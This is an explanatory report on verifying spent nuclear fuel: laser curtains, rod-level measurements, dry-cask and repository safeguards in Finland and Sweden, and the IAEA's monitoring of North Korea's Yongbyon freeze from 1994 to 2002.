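*Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2021) describes the current laser curtain, a unit with 32 laser beams that scans its surroundings 5 to 20 times a second. It has a range of up to 200 m and an accuracy of 3 cm, and sits in the same type of tamper-indicating housing as an IAEA surveillance camera. Software divides the hall into zones, some as small as the parking position of one cask, with separate levels for casks and cranes. When an object enters a zone, the system records the time and place, saves the laser data and can trigger a camera. A declared transfer should produce a predictable sequence of events, from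 the truck's arrival to the final parking position.

The curtain supplies its own light, so it works in a dark hall as long as it has power. Because it measures distance, a photograph held in front of it would not pass for the real hall. The 3 cm accuracy applies to distance, not to the smallest object the curtain can detect. The 32 beams cover 40 degrees vertically, so at 20 m they are on average about 45 cm apart. A cask cannot pass between them, but a tool or a thin cable might.

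The most detailed published tests took place in Argentina, where a dry store for spent fuel at the Atucha I power plant needed a second system alongside its cameras. *Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) advance technology* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial at a similar store in November 2019. The team used two simpler laser heads, each scanning a single horizontal plane, and moved cardboard boxes through the area on sticks to imitate a transfer flask. The system raised an alarm for every event. But black boxes reflected less light and looked smaller, and one did not show up when its corners pointed at the sensors. The system then reported only that the perimeter had changed, presumably because the box blocked the view of the wall behind it. A reviewer who didn't know that an undetected object could cause this alarm could dismiss it as a minor fault.

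The two heads were also out of sync by two seconds. If a crane carries a flask at 20 cm a second, this offset misaligns the flask's two sides by 40 cm in the combined image. The system recorded only when triggered, so the team recommended adding short recordings at set times. Despite these faults, Moreira and colleagues judged the curtain suitable as one of two measures at the store.

In Germany, laser curtains are attractive because they would reduce work near closely packed, radioactive casks. Lorenzon (2022), in *New Technologies for Safeguarding Spent Fuel Storage Facilities*, notes that a curtain would let inspectors monitor casks without being present. For a trial at Gundremmingen, Sequeira and colleagues planned to install four units in September 2021 to cover one storage hall and its entrance. They also named Belgium, Finland and Slovakia as countries for operational use. Progress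 since then appears to have been slow, as *Nuclear Safeguards* (2023), a set of conference slides, still listed laser curtains as under development.

### Hidden surfaces, honest changes and the first scan

A laser scan cannot show what is inside a wall, under a cask or behind insulation. Jung and colleagues describe other tools for some of these places. Ground-penetrating radar can reveal a metal box under a floor. It reaches up to 15 m into dry granite or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 m into moist clay. An infrared camera may show a warm pipe behind a wall. If somebody has replaced a pipe with one of the same shape, a portable X-ray instrument can identify the alloy in seconds.

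Most differences between scans have innocent causes. Operators replace pumps, put up scaffolding and leave trolleys in corridors, and inspectors have to compare each change with what the state has declared. Once they accept a change, they need to add it to the reference model, or the software will flag it at every visit. But updating the model can hide gradual alterations. If the threshold is 9 mm and a wall moves 5 mm a year, comparing each annual scan only with the previous one will never raise an alarm, even after ten years, when the wall has moved 5 cm. Inspectors should keep the original model and compare new scans with it too.

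Corrosion causes a similar problem on containers. Pits and rust help make a surface unique, but they keep growing, and handling adds dents. Inspectors can update the reference scan at each visit while the match is still good. After many years without a visit, they may be unable to tell the original container from a substitute.

A precise model of a plant is also sensitive because it could reveal an industrial process to a competitor or help somebody plan an attack. One solution would be to keep the model at the plant in a sealed cabinet and take only its hash to Vienna. Inspectors could then check at the next visit that nobody had altered the file, but they would have to compare scans on site, and the host could deny them the model by refusing access.

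As with eddy-current scans, the comparison cannot reveal anything done before the first scan, such as a pipe already hidden in a wall or an earlier repair to a flask. Inspectors can avoid much of this problem in a new building by scanning during construction, before concrete and cladding cover the pipes.

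## Spent fuel in pools, dry casks and underground repositories

A laser scan can confirm that a repository's tunnels match their declared design, but it cannot show what is inside the canisters. For that, inspectors rely on measurements they made while the fuel was still under water. They can remeasure fuel in a pool within minutes. Once the fuel is in a dry cask, remeasuring it usually requires opening the cask, and nobody plans to reopen a canister in a backfilled tunnel. With each move, both the original measurement and the evidence that it is still valid become harder to replace.

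### Counting fuel and viewing its glow

A fuel assembly is a bundle of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. In a pool, the assemblies stand upright in racks under several metres of water, which stops most of the radiation but is clear enough to see through. An inspector on the bridge above can count them, compare their positions with the operator's map and read serial numbers with an underwater camera. This is a large job at a central store. Clab, Sweden's interim store, held about 33,000 assemblies containing 61 tonnes of plutonium, according to Swedish regulators writing in the ESARDA Bulletin (2018), a European safeguards journal.

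Counting assemblies reveals an empty position but does not detect a steel dummy with a copied number. To confirm that an assembly is spent fuel, inspectors look for Cherenkov light. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons loose in the water, and electrons that travel faster than light does in water (about three quarters of its speed in a vacuum) give off a bluish and ultraviolet glow. The inspector points an ultraviolet-sensitive viewer straight down at the assembly. Real fuel is brightest in the narrow channels between its rods, while a dummy shows only stray light from neighbouring assemblies. The glow fades as fuel ages, and a closed container hides it, as with the rods North Korea canned in the 1990s.

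A digital version of the viewer measures the brightness, which inspectors can compare with the value they expect from the fuel's history. Hellesen and Grape of Uppsala University, also in the ESARDA Bulletin, report that the measured and expected values agree to within 30 per cent. They therefore assume that the viewer always reveals the loss of half the rods, reveals the loss of a quarter of them in 50 per cent of cases, and never reveals the loss of a single rod.

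### Missing assemblies and missing rods

An item has a gross defect if all its declared material is missing, and a partial defect if only some of it is. Swedish regulators note that power plant staff have exchanged individual rods in their pools, so partial defects are a practical possibility. They also argue that the fuel at Clab counts as difficult to dismantle because the necessary equipment is not there. That argument holds only while inspectors can be sure that nobody has brought the equipment in.

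Hellesen and Grape modelled an assembly with 264 rods, each containing about 20 g of plutonium. Someone could obtain 8 kg, a significant quantity, by taking half the rods from each of three assemblies or one rod from each of 400. The table applies the IAEA's sampling formula to such thefts, assuming an instrument that never misses a defect.

| Rods taken from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Share to measure for a 95% chance |
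|---|---|---|
| 132 | 3 | 63% |
| 26 | 15 | 18% |
| 5 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 400 | 0.75% |

Sampling is more likely to catch small thefts from many assemblies than large thefts from a few, provided the instrument can detect the small losses. Large losses are easier for the instrument to detect, but inspectors must check nearly every assembly to find the few affected.

Hellesen and Grape simulated a combination of three methods: Cherenkov viewing of every assembly, a hypothetical instrument for detecting 10 per cent defects used on every fourth, and a scanner that can detect the removal of a single rod used on every hundredth. The combination was weak against the theft of about five rods per assembly, which was too few for the first two methods to detect. By the same sampling formula, scanning one assembly in 100 gives only a 55 per cent chance of catching such a theft, while scanning one in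 20 gives a 98 per cent chance.

### Finding single rods

The scanner uses passive gamma emission tomography, which resembles a hospital scan except that the radiation comes from the object itself. The operator places the assembly in a ring with a 33 cm opening, where two banks of 91 detectors rotate around it. Each detector sits behind a narrow slit, so it registers gamma rays from only one direction at a time. Software calculates which arrangement of radioactive rods would have produced the measured counts.

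The IAEA approved the device in 2017. In tests that year at Finland's two nuclear power stations, a scan took about five minutes. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) reports that field teams had measured 155 assemblies by 2025, some of which had been out of the reactor for 42 years. One image clearly shows two missing rods and four channels that are empty by design. The paper doesn't report how often the device fails to detect missing rods, and a few clear images are not enough to estimate this.

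Rods in the middle of an assembly are the hardest to image because the uranium around them absorbs much of their radiation. In fuel that has cooled for 20 years or more, most of the useful gamma rays come from caesium-137, and few of those escape from the centre. Europium-154 emits more penetrating rays but has a half-life of 8.6 years. Each scan shows a single cross-section, so a rod shortened above or below that height would look normal unless the team scanned at several heights.

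A dummy rod with another gamma source inside might also pass for fuel, so the Finnish regulator, STUK, has built a second instrument to test for fissile material. Some of the neutrons that leave an assembly slow down in the water, return and cause further fissions. The instrument counts neutrons, slides a cadmium shield around the fuel to absorb the returning ones, and counts again. The count drops if fissile material is present. The ratio of the first count to the second would be 0.97 if neutrons caused no further fission in an assembly. For most of the Finnish assemblies measured, it was between 1.03 and 1.05. Rimppi (2025), in the slides for *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland*, says it is easy to tell that fissile material is present but harder to work out how much.

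Finland will mount both instruments on one rack in the pool and measure every assembly before disposal, which avoids the sampling problem. This takes more time, but it suits a country that will bury its fuel permanently.

### Loading a dry cask

Operators often move older fuel to dry casks, thick-walled containers of steel or concrete, to free space in their pools. A cask with 24 assemblies of the size Hellesen and Grape describe could hold up to 144 kg of plutonium, or 18 significant quantities. Inspectors have to link their pool measurements to the closed cask. A typical loading campaign runs as follows:

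1. Inspectors check the serial numbers and measure the assemblies chosen for the cask.
2. The operator lowers the cask into the pool and loads it under water, while an inspector or a camera records which assemblies go in.
3. The operator puts on the lid, lifts the cask out, drains and dries it, and bolts or welds it shut.
4. Inspectors seal the cask, and surveillance covers its journey to the store.

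The third step can take days. Inspectors cannot attach the final seal until the crew has finished with the lid, so until then they rely mainly on cameras. If the cameras fail while the cask is still in the pool building, the operator can put the cask back under water and inspectors can look inside. A failure a week later might mean unpacking a dried and welded cask.

In the store, inspectors normally rely on dual containment and surveillance (C/S), which means two independent measures such as a seal on the cask lid and a camera in the hall. A second seal on the lid would not protect the cask's base.

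Inspectors can fix the cask in place so that they don't have to lift it to check its base. For example, they can pass a seal's wire through a lifting lug on the cask and a steel bracket anchored in the floor. The wire has to be short, since 5 cm of slack would let somebody raise the cask by up to 5 cm and perhaps work underneath. If the floor has no good anchor, inspectors could join neighbouring casks together, although the operator would then have to break several seals to move one. Either way, inspectors also need to know from the building's design that nobody can reach the base through the floor.

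### When both measures fail

If both measures on a cask fail, inspectors can first look for other evidence that covers the same period. Crane records, footage from a camera at the gate and the weight of the cask may all indicate that it stayed where it was. This evidence makes diversion less likely, but doesn't restore the original basis for concluding that no fuel was diverted. Moving the cask back to a pool and measuring the assemblies would restore it, but this is slow, costs money and exposes workers to radiation, and a closed power station may no longer have a pool.

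Researchers have looked for ways to measure fuel through the cask wall. Measuring neutrons is the most practical. Most neutrons from old fuel come from curium-244, and some pass through the wall. Inspectors can record the counts around a newly loaded cask and repeat the measurement later. Half the remaining curium decays every 18 years, so after ten years the count should have fallen to 68 per cent of its original value. Missing fuel at the centre is hard to detect because the outer assemblies shield the inner ones and also emit neutrons. Someone could also imitate the expected count with another neutron source.

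Muons penetrate better. These particles, which cosmic rays create in the atmosphere, arrive at a rate of about 10,000 per minute on each horizontal square metre at sea level. Dense material deflects them slightly. The typical angle, in radians, is about

(13.6 MeV ÷ muon energy) × √(thickness in radiation lengths)

A radiation length measures how strongly a material scatters muons, and is about 18 mm in steel and 3 mm in solid uranium. Suppose a muon with an energy of 3,000 MeV crosses two steel walls and a row of six assemblies, a total of about 82 radiation lengths. Its typical deflection is 2.35°. If one assembly is missing, the thickness falls to about 73 radiation lengths and the deflection to 2.22°. Each muon scatters at random, so detectors on both sides of the cask have to record thousands of them. Muons travelling nearly horizontally are scarce, so a measurement can take days or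 weeks. Physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States showed in 2018 that the method can reveal missing assemblies in a sealed cask. A single missing rod would change the average angle by less than a thousandth of a degree, so muons cannot replace measurement in the pool for detecting partial defects.

Radioactive decay in spent fuel produces antineutrinos, which no shielding can block, but detectors also miss almost all of them. The usual detector liquids register only antineutrinos above 1.8 MeV, and in old fuel nearly all of these come from the decay of strontium-90 and its product, yttrium-90. A rough calculation for 10 tonnes of fuel, 20 to 30 years old and 10 m away, gives about 25 detections a year per tonne of liquid. If one assembly in 24 were missing, that count would drop by about one. Distinguishing this drop from chance at three standard deviations would take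 some 5,200 detections, or about 200 tonnes of liquid for a year, even with no background radiation and no other casks nearby. At 5 m, about 50 tonnes would be enough.

For *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 experts about possible uses of neutrino detectors. They concluded that there is a real need to measure the contents of dry casks, which the technology might meet, but that repositories are an unlikely use. Distance alone makes their conclusion about repositories plausible, because the signal from a canister 430 m down is about 1,800 times weaker at the surface than it would be 10 m from the canister.

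### Onkalo and the last chance to measure

Finland's repository, Onkalo, lies about 430 m down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. Its owner, Posiva, will pack the fuel into copper canisters at an encapsulation plant on the same site. The government granted both facilities an operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). It is the world's first such licence for spent fuel.

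Posiva had not yet begun to dispose of fuel at that point. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK must first inspect the facility and that Posiva gave no detailed schedule for starting. In August the company had still hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Nuclear News. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a trial run began in August 2024 with five canisters of non-radioactive test elements, and that the crew brought one canister back up to the encapsulation plant. In late August 2026 Posiva drilled the first hole for real fuel, which is 8.4 m deep and took about ten hours to drill, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). Technicians had installed most of the safeguards equipment by October 2025, according to Rimppi.

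The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, of which Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year. A canister will hold about 2 tonnes of uranium on average. Spent fuel contains up to 1 per cent plutonium, so one canister could hold up to 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities.

*Study on the Near Real Time (NRT) impact of Safeguards measures* (2014) treats encapsulation as the point after which inspectors can no longer verify the fuel. In principle, they could measure it just before the crew closes the canister, so that they would have to maintain continuity of knowledge for almost no time. *A realistic and flexible safeguards approach for the Finnish encapsulation plant* explains that nobody could guarantee a fully tested tomography system by the early 2020s. The inspectorates therefore planned to measure the fuel earlier, in the power stations'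 ponds, using methods they already had, and then maintain continuity of knowledge until it was inside its canister.

This choice keeps a slow measurement out of the encapsulation line, but adds a journey during which the evidence could fail. If it does, inspectors can scan the fuel again at the encapsulation plant. Rimppi and colleagues report that the tomography device also works well in air. The neutron instrument needs water around the fuel, so the team would have to adapt it or use another. They may routinely measure fuel from the Loviisa power station at the encapsulation plant, because it travels much further than fuel from Olkiluoto.

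### Confirming the evidence before the weld

Ordinarily, an inspector can review last month's images and ask for a new measurement if something is wrong. At Onkalo, the fuel might be in the rock by then. The IAEA and Euratom therefore began developing software that compares data from unattended instruments with the operator's declarations during the process. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari et al., 2024) describes how it should work. If the data match the declarations, the software should notify the inspectorates, STUK and the operator shortly after the instruments collect the data, and before each practically irreversible step, such as welding a canister or lowering it into its hole. If the data do not match, an inspector has to decide what to do.

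The operator depends on prompt answers because it will run the plant in continuous campaigns of several days. Murtezi, Zein and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Near Real-Time Data Analysis and Decision-Making in EPGR Safeguards*, call the inspectorates' approvals time-critical and plan for cases in which the inspectorates cannot give one. If each canister needs four confirmations and one confirmation in 100 fails because of a harmless fault, a plant handling 60 canisters a year would stop unnecessarily two or three times a year. That seems tolerable if there is space to park an unwelded canister while somebody investigates. Without that space, inspectors would be under pressure to approve first and investigate later, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

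*Achieving Safeguards Objectives for the Encapsulation Plant and Geological Repository in Finland* (Ames, Barroso Junior and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA, Euratom and STUK chose their measures together before operations began. Because the inspectorates took part in the design early, the builders could include cameras, detectors and cable routes in the plans instead of adding them to a finished, radioactive plant.

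### Keeping track of the canister

Once the crew has welded the lid, inspectors track the canister instead of the individual fuel assemblies. Canisters of one type look alike, so a swap would be hard to notice. Stamping a deep number into the copper is unattractive because the copper has to resist corrosion for a very long time, so researchers have studied the weld instead. Lam Redondo's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* describes a laser system that records the weld's surface profile as a natural signature. European researchers are also developing an ultrasonic method.

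The signature's usefulness depends on the route. In Sweden, the encapsulation plant will stand beside Clab, 360 km from the repository at Forsmark. A ship will carry each canister in a shielded transport cask, which will stay closed until it is underground. Inspectors at the repository entrance will therefore be unable to read the canister's identity, although the IAEA's model approach assumes that they can. They will have to rely on evidence that nobody opened the transport cask on the way. The Swedish regulators see a unique identifier as a way to help resolve anomalies, not as a routine check.

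| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Final measurement of the fuel | Mainly in the power stations' ponds | At the encapsulation plant |
| Canisters a year | Up to 60 | About 150 |
| From encapsulation to repository | On the same site | By ship |
| Status in late 2026 | Licensed, awaiting final inspection | Under construction |

Sweden is well behind Finland. Vattenfall's *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel* dates the start of construction to January 2025 and expects the first disposal at the end of the 2030s. World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository* had given the mid-2030s. The Swedish regulator must approve SKB's safety report before SKB can start tunnelling, and SKB says it has submitted the safety analysis.

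### Letting the operator handle the seals

Sweden plans to fill about one canister every working day. If one inspector had to attach a seal to each transport cask and another had to remove it at Forsmark, they would perform 300 seal operations a year, or 13,500 over the planned 45 years of operation. Swedish regulators therefore want a system that the operator's staff can attach and detach themselves and that still gives other countries credible assurance.

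This goes further than the usual rule for electronic seals, which allows a plant's staff to attach a seal but requires inspectors to verify it before anyone removes it. Remote reading could preserve that check without requiring inspectors to travel. The seal would send its signed log to the inspectorate, and the crew at Forsmark would wait for the inspectorate's clearance before opening the loop.

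Signed data show that the loop stayed closed, but not that the crew put it around the right cask or through the lid. A dishonest crew could attach a genuine seal to a bracket that holds nothing shut. Inspectors would need a camera that records each attachment, and preferably a fitting that allows the loop to be threaded only one way. They would also need to account for every unused seal, since the operator would keep a stock. Unannounced visits add a check that does not depend on the equipment. If inspectors attended 30 of the 300 operations at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of witnessing an irregular operation if there were only one, and an 88 per cent chance of witnessing at least one if there were 20.

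With these safeguards, operator-applied seals seem acceptable for transport casks. Letting the operator apply the first seal after the final measurement is harder to justify, because any error or deception at that point would carry through to every later check. At Sweden's encapsulation plant, inspectors could monitor that step with their own unattended equipment.

### Watching the shafts and the rock

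In the Swedish plan, the underground part of the repository is a black box. Instruments at the ramp and shafts confirm that full transport casks go in and that only empty ones come out. Inspectors can weigh a returning cask and measure its gamma rays and neutrons. They would visit the tunnels only to check the design, not to count canisters or examine seals. Inspectors already check the design at Onkalo with the laser scanners that Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues describe.

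The rock serves as the containment, so inspectors need to know that nobody has made another way in. Pentti and Okko, in the ESARDA Bulletin, assessed what Posiva's existing environmental monitoring could contribute. Its seismic network accurately detects blasting, both underground and on the surface, but would not reliably detect quieter methods of excavation. Water pressure, which Posiva records every hour in more than 200 sections of deep boreholes, is a useful second indicator. A new tunnel drains the water-bearing cracks it crosses, however it is dug, and the resulting drop in pressure can spread over long distances and last for years. But the pressure data locate the tunnel poorly and would not reveal one that avoided those cracks.

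These instruments belong to the operator, so the IAEA would have to authenticate the data or check them against its own data. STUK also has staff at the site almost all the time. Their presence is valuable to the Finnish public, but the IAEA cannot treat a state authority's presence as independent evidence about the same state.

### After the repository closes

Posiva expects to continue disposal until the 2120s and then backfill and close the repository. Responsibility for the fuel will pass to the Finnish state. Safeguards will continue after closure because the IAEA does not regard spent fuel in a repository as irrecoverable. Spent fuel becomes easier to steal and process as it ages, because the radiation that makes it dangerous to handle fades much faster than the plutonium decays. Caesium-137, a major source of that radiation, has a half-life of 30 years, compared with 24,000 years for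 plutonium-239. After 300 years, only about a thousandth of the caesium but most of the plutonium will remain.

Digging up the buried fuel would still be a large and visible project. At 2 m a day, sinking a new 430 m shaft would take about seven months, and the excavators would then still have to reach a canister. Satellite images and occasional visits should reveal the spoil heaps, buildings and traffic in time. Excavation from a nearby mine or another underground site would be harder to notice, so seismic or pressure data would help most there.

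Future inspectors will also need to know what is buried where. The licence requires Posiva to preserve essential data for the state. An independent copy of the safeguards records would be sensible, because a state that controlled the only copy could alter it.

### How much continuity can carry

Specialists disagree about how much monitoring the buried fuel needs. The Swedish regulators say the IAEA's 2010 model approaches give too little weight to the agency's broader conclusion about a state. They argue that if the IAEA has found no undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in Sweden, periodic design checks, visits and satellite images are enough, and continuous seismic monitoring is unnecessary. A state without a secret reprocessing plant could do little with stolen spent fuel. By contrast, Lam Redondo, writing for the IAEA, lists seismic monitoring among the techniques that could reduce the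 need for inspections.

STUK's researchers worry more about having too little evidence. They warn in the ESARDA Bulletin that if their safeguards project failed, people might question the credibility of the whole disposal concept, and later generations might not have enough information to be sure that all the fuel was there.

The Swedish argument is reasonable for any given year, but the IAEA has to draw the broader conclusion anew each year, and it can change. If a country lost that conclusion in 2060, inspectors could increase their monitoring from then on, but they could not go back to record what happened at the repository in 2045 or remeasure the canisters from that year. This is a reason to collect inexpensive data from the start, even if inspectors seldom look at them, especially where the operator already records them for safety reasons.

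Even with more monitoring, continuity of knowledge will not be perfect over a century of operations. If the evidence were unbroken for 99.9 per cent of Onkalo's canisters, about three would still be buried with a gap in their history. While the tunnel is open, the operator can bring such a canister back, as Posiva's crew did in the trial. After backfilling, the inspectorate would have to decide whether to accept the remaining evidence or ask Finland to dig the canister out.

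## Monitoring the Yongbyon freeze in North Korea, 1994 to 2002

From November 1994 to December 2002, IAEA inspectors checked that the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, stayed shut. They lacked the advantages of Onkalo, where the host state helped to plan the safeguards and inspectors can measure the fuel before it goes underground. Throughout the freeze, the agency and the North Korean government disagreed about how much plutonium the country had already made.

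### A disputed starting point

In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 g of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had in fact reprocessed fuel several times since 1989, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The plutonium and the liquid waste should have come from the same fuel, but they did not match. The samples indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites.

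The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to find out. North Korea said it was the first core, loaded when the reactor started in 1986. If the operator had secretly replaced an earlier core, the plutonium in that core would be missing from the declaration. Inspectors wanted to select and secure rods during refuelling so that later measurements could show how long the rods had been in the reactor. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core without allowing this. By early June the opportunity had gone, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the situation irreversible.

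The same report describes an earlier gap in the evidence from the reprocessing plant. Surveillance failed for certain periods between February 1993 and March 1994, and inspectors later found broken seals. They took samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points. The results available by September 1994 showed no sign that the plant had processed recently irradiated fuel. This was useful evidence against a large reprocessing campaign, but it did not replace the missing surveillance record.

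### What the freeze required

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities within a month and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange to supply two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first was ready. The IAEA circulated the text as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 Between the United States of America* (1994). In it, North Korea promises "full cooperation" with the agency's monitoring. The IAEA was not a party to the deal, but the UN Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze.

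The freeze covered five facilities: a working reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, a fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant, and two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. The 200-megawatt reactor was at Taechon, and the other facilities were at Yongbyon. *Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) estimated that the three reactors could produce 282 kg of plutonium a year, or about 35 significant quantities. The 5-megawatt reactor accounted for only 6 kg of this.

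The IAEA interpreted the freeze as ruling out operation and construction, including new buildings related to the frozen ones. Operators could still do maintenance or move material, but only under the agency's observation or other arrangements it had made.

Monitoring a freeze is a narrower task than full safeguards. Inspectors can show that a reactor has stayed shut since November 1994 if they have a reliable record from that date, without knowing what it produced in 1989. They also need a complete and correct inventory to conclude that a state has diverted no nuclear material. The Agreed Framework postponed establishing that inventory by requiring North Korea to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement only when a significant part of the light-water reactor project was complete, but before it received the key nuclear components.

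The IAEA and North Korea also disagreed about the legal basis for monitoring. The IAEA regarded it as part of its work under the safeguards agreement, whereas North Korea said it accepted monitoring only because of its deal with Washington. North Korea submitted no accounting reports for the frozen facilities. Inspections resumed in March 1996 at smaller facilities outside the freeze, such as a research reactor and a fuel rod store, where inspectors could measure the material and examine accounting reports.

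In its safeguards statement for 2000, the IAEA reported that it had been able to monitor the freeze but could not rule out that North Korea had diverted nuclear material. The findings are consistent because the first covered only five facilities after 1994, while the second covered the whole country and included the years before the freeze.

### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

Inspectors visited the frozen facilities from 23 to 28 November 1994 and confirmed that the three working ones had shut down and that construction of the other two had stopped. They photographed the unfinished reactors and returned a few times a year to compare them with the photographs. Visual monitoring was easy here because any substantial work on a power station between visits would leave visible changes.

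At the three completed facilities, inspectors relied mainly on seals, which they attached to equipment and installations and checked often. Cameras covered some areas. Where North Korea did not allow seals, inspectors made visits with between 20 minutes and an hour of warning, which they could do because they lived nearby. The Mail & Guardian's *The core of Korea's nuclear threat* (2002) describes two inspectors who spent each day checking seals, reviewing camera footage for signs of manipulation and looking at the fuel canisters in the pool.

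The reprocessing plant's mixer-settlers, which help to separate plutonium from uranium and waste, were harder to monitor than the rest of the plant. North Korea said they needed regular maintenance in case the agreement collapsed and it wanted to restart the plant. Inspectors let the operators run them briefly each month under observation, but could not be sure that nobody ran them at other times. The IAEA developed sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals, and in 1998 it expected to install them that summer.

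### Canning 8,000 fuel rods

The fuel unloaded in 1994 was the most urgent concern. It contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium and was in poor condition. A US official who helped set up the storage project found murky water, broken filters and rods lying untidily in metal baskets (Alvarez 2003). The rods' magnesium alloy casing was corroding, and the exposed uranium metal could catch fire if lifted out of the water.

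The United States paid for equipment and contractors, and North Korea supplied labour. Workers brushed and rinsed the rods under water and put them in about 400 stainless steel cans, roughly 20 rods in each. They filled each can with argon containing a little oxygen, which slowed the corrosion, and closed it with about 20 bolts. The IAEA asked for a design change to the storage racks so that inspectors could seal the cans in place under water.

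Canning began at the end of April 1996. The IAEA expected it to finish in early 1997, but the teams did not finish until the end of April 2000, and they canned only the rods they could retrieve (IAEA, *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*, 2000). The agency needed three or four inspectors on site during the canning.

Canning was also the natural time to measure the fuel, but North Korea allowed only simple checks. Inspectors could confirm that each rod was irradiated and, by weighing it, that it was uranium metal. They could not measure the rods' plutonium or record the detailed gamma spectra that would have helped establish their history. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), which includes a report by the IAEA's director general, warned that later measurements would be less accurate and might require opening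 the cans at considerable cost.

The seals therefore preserved a count of irradiated rods, but no measured quantity of plutonium. The count was enough to detect a large removal. At the upper estimate of 75 g of plutonium per can, removing 8 kg would mean emptying at least 107 cans. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who opened 12 of the 400 cans at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those emptied, provided they could recognise dummy rods. But if the seals were broken, inspectors could not prove rod by rod that the fuel was the same. Wolfsthal suggested looking for disturbed silt, damaged bolts and changes in weight, but acknowledged that the conclusion would remain partly subjective.

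### Disputes over the plant's past

The liquid waste at the reprocessing plant could help show how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. Inspectors asked to install instruments to continuously measure the waste's level and density. Seals and cameras were not enough, because the tanks were connected to inaccessible pipes through which somebody could remove or dilute the waste without opening a sealed lid. North Korea refused the instruments and said that the valves were closed, but inspectors could not verify this.

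North Korea argued that the waste tanks concerned its 1992 declaration, which the Agreed Framework allowed it to settle later. This was a defensible reading of the timetable, but altering the waste in the meantime would have violated the freeze and destroyed evidence. The agreement required North Korea to cooperate with monitoring but did not explicitly require it to preserve evidence of its past nuclear activities. American officials told GAO that this duty was implicit.

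The other disputes followed a similar pattern:

| Subject | What inspectors could do | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Components for the unfinished reactors | Photograph the sites and ask for information | Whether North Korea had made more graphite blocks than it admitted |
| Other technical buildings at the frozen sites | Visit some of them, with wider access by 2001 | Whether all of them had stayed free of prohibited work |
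| Operating records | Identify and list some documents from February 2000 | Whether the records would survive unchanged, since North Korea refused to let inspectors seal them |
| Traces of past work | Take no environmental swipe samples, even outside the freeze | Whether dust at the sites contained evidence of undeclared activity |

GAO found no evidence that the disputes had undermined the central purpose of the freeze. American officials said nothing suggested misuse of the technical buildings, and they considered the problems tolerable as long as the plants stayed shut. The IAEA was more worried about the future, because some of the isotopes that would reveal how long the fuel had been in the reactor were decaying, and the delay was reducing what inspectors could learn from simple measurements. Inspectors could still measure the total plutonium whenever North Korea permitted it.

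Critics of the agreement said that it rewarded a state for breaking its obligations and let it renegotiate them. US officials replied that North Korea would not compromise on this point and that the freeze was the best deal available. According to officials familiar with the talks, North Korea saw the delay as leverage to make the United States keep its promises. If so, North Korea would have lost much of that leverage by giving a full account of its past nuclear activities.

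The timetable eventually became a problem. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (2001) estimates that verifying the original declaration would take three to four years with full cooperation. By 2002 the consortium building the light-water reactors planned to deliver the first key components in mid-2005. To finish by then, inspectors would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. According to the IAEA, 17 rounds of technical talks, the last in November 2001, produced no progress on the main issues.

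### The events of December 2002

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November, and North Korea gave this as its reason for ending the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what happened next:

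| Date | Event | Material or equipment affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | All nuclear facilities |
| 21 December | North Korean staff cut most seals and disable surveillance at the reactor | The reactor and 20 damaged spent fuel rods in dry storage |
| 22 December | They cut all seals and disable all cameras at the fuel pond | More than 8,000 spent fuel rods |
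| 23 December | They cut seals at the fabrication plant | Scrap containing nuclear material, and equipment |
| 23–24 December | They remove seals and disable cameras at the reprocessing plant | A small amount of plutonium powder, and plutonium in waste |
| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors to leave | |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave | |

The safeguards agreement allowed North Korea to operate the reactor provided inspectors could monitor the fuel, so the IAEA did not insist that it stay shut. The agency proposed a meeting to work out which devices were needed only for the freeze and which had to remain, and on 21 December it sent a list, which North Korea ignored. The IAEA (2002) complained that cutting the seals had prevented an orderly change from monitoring a closed reactor to monitoring a running one.

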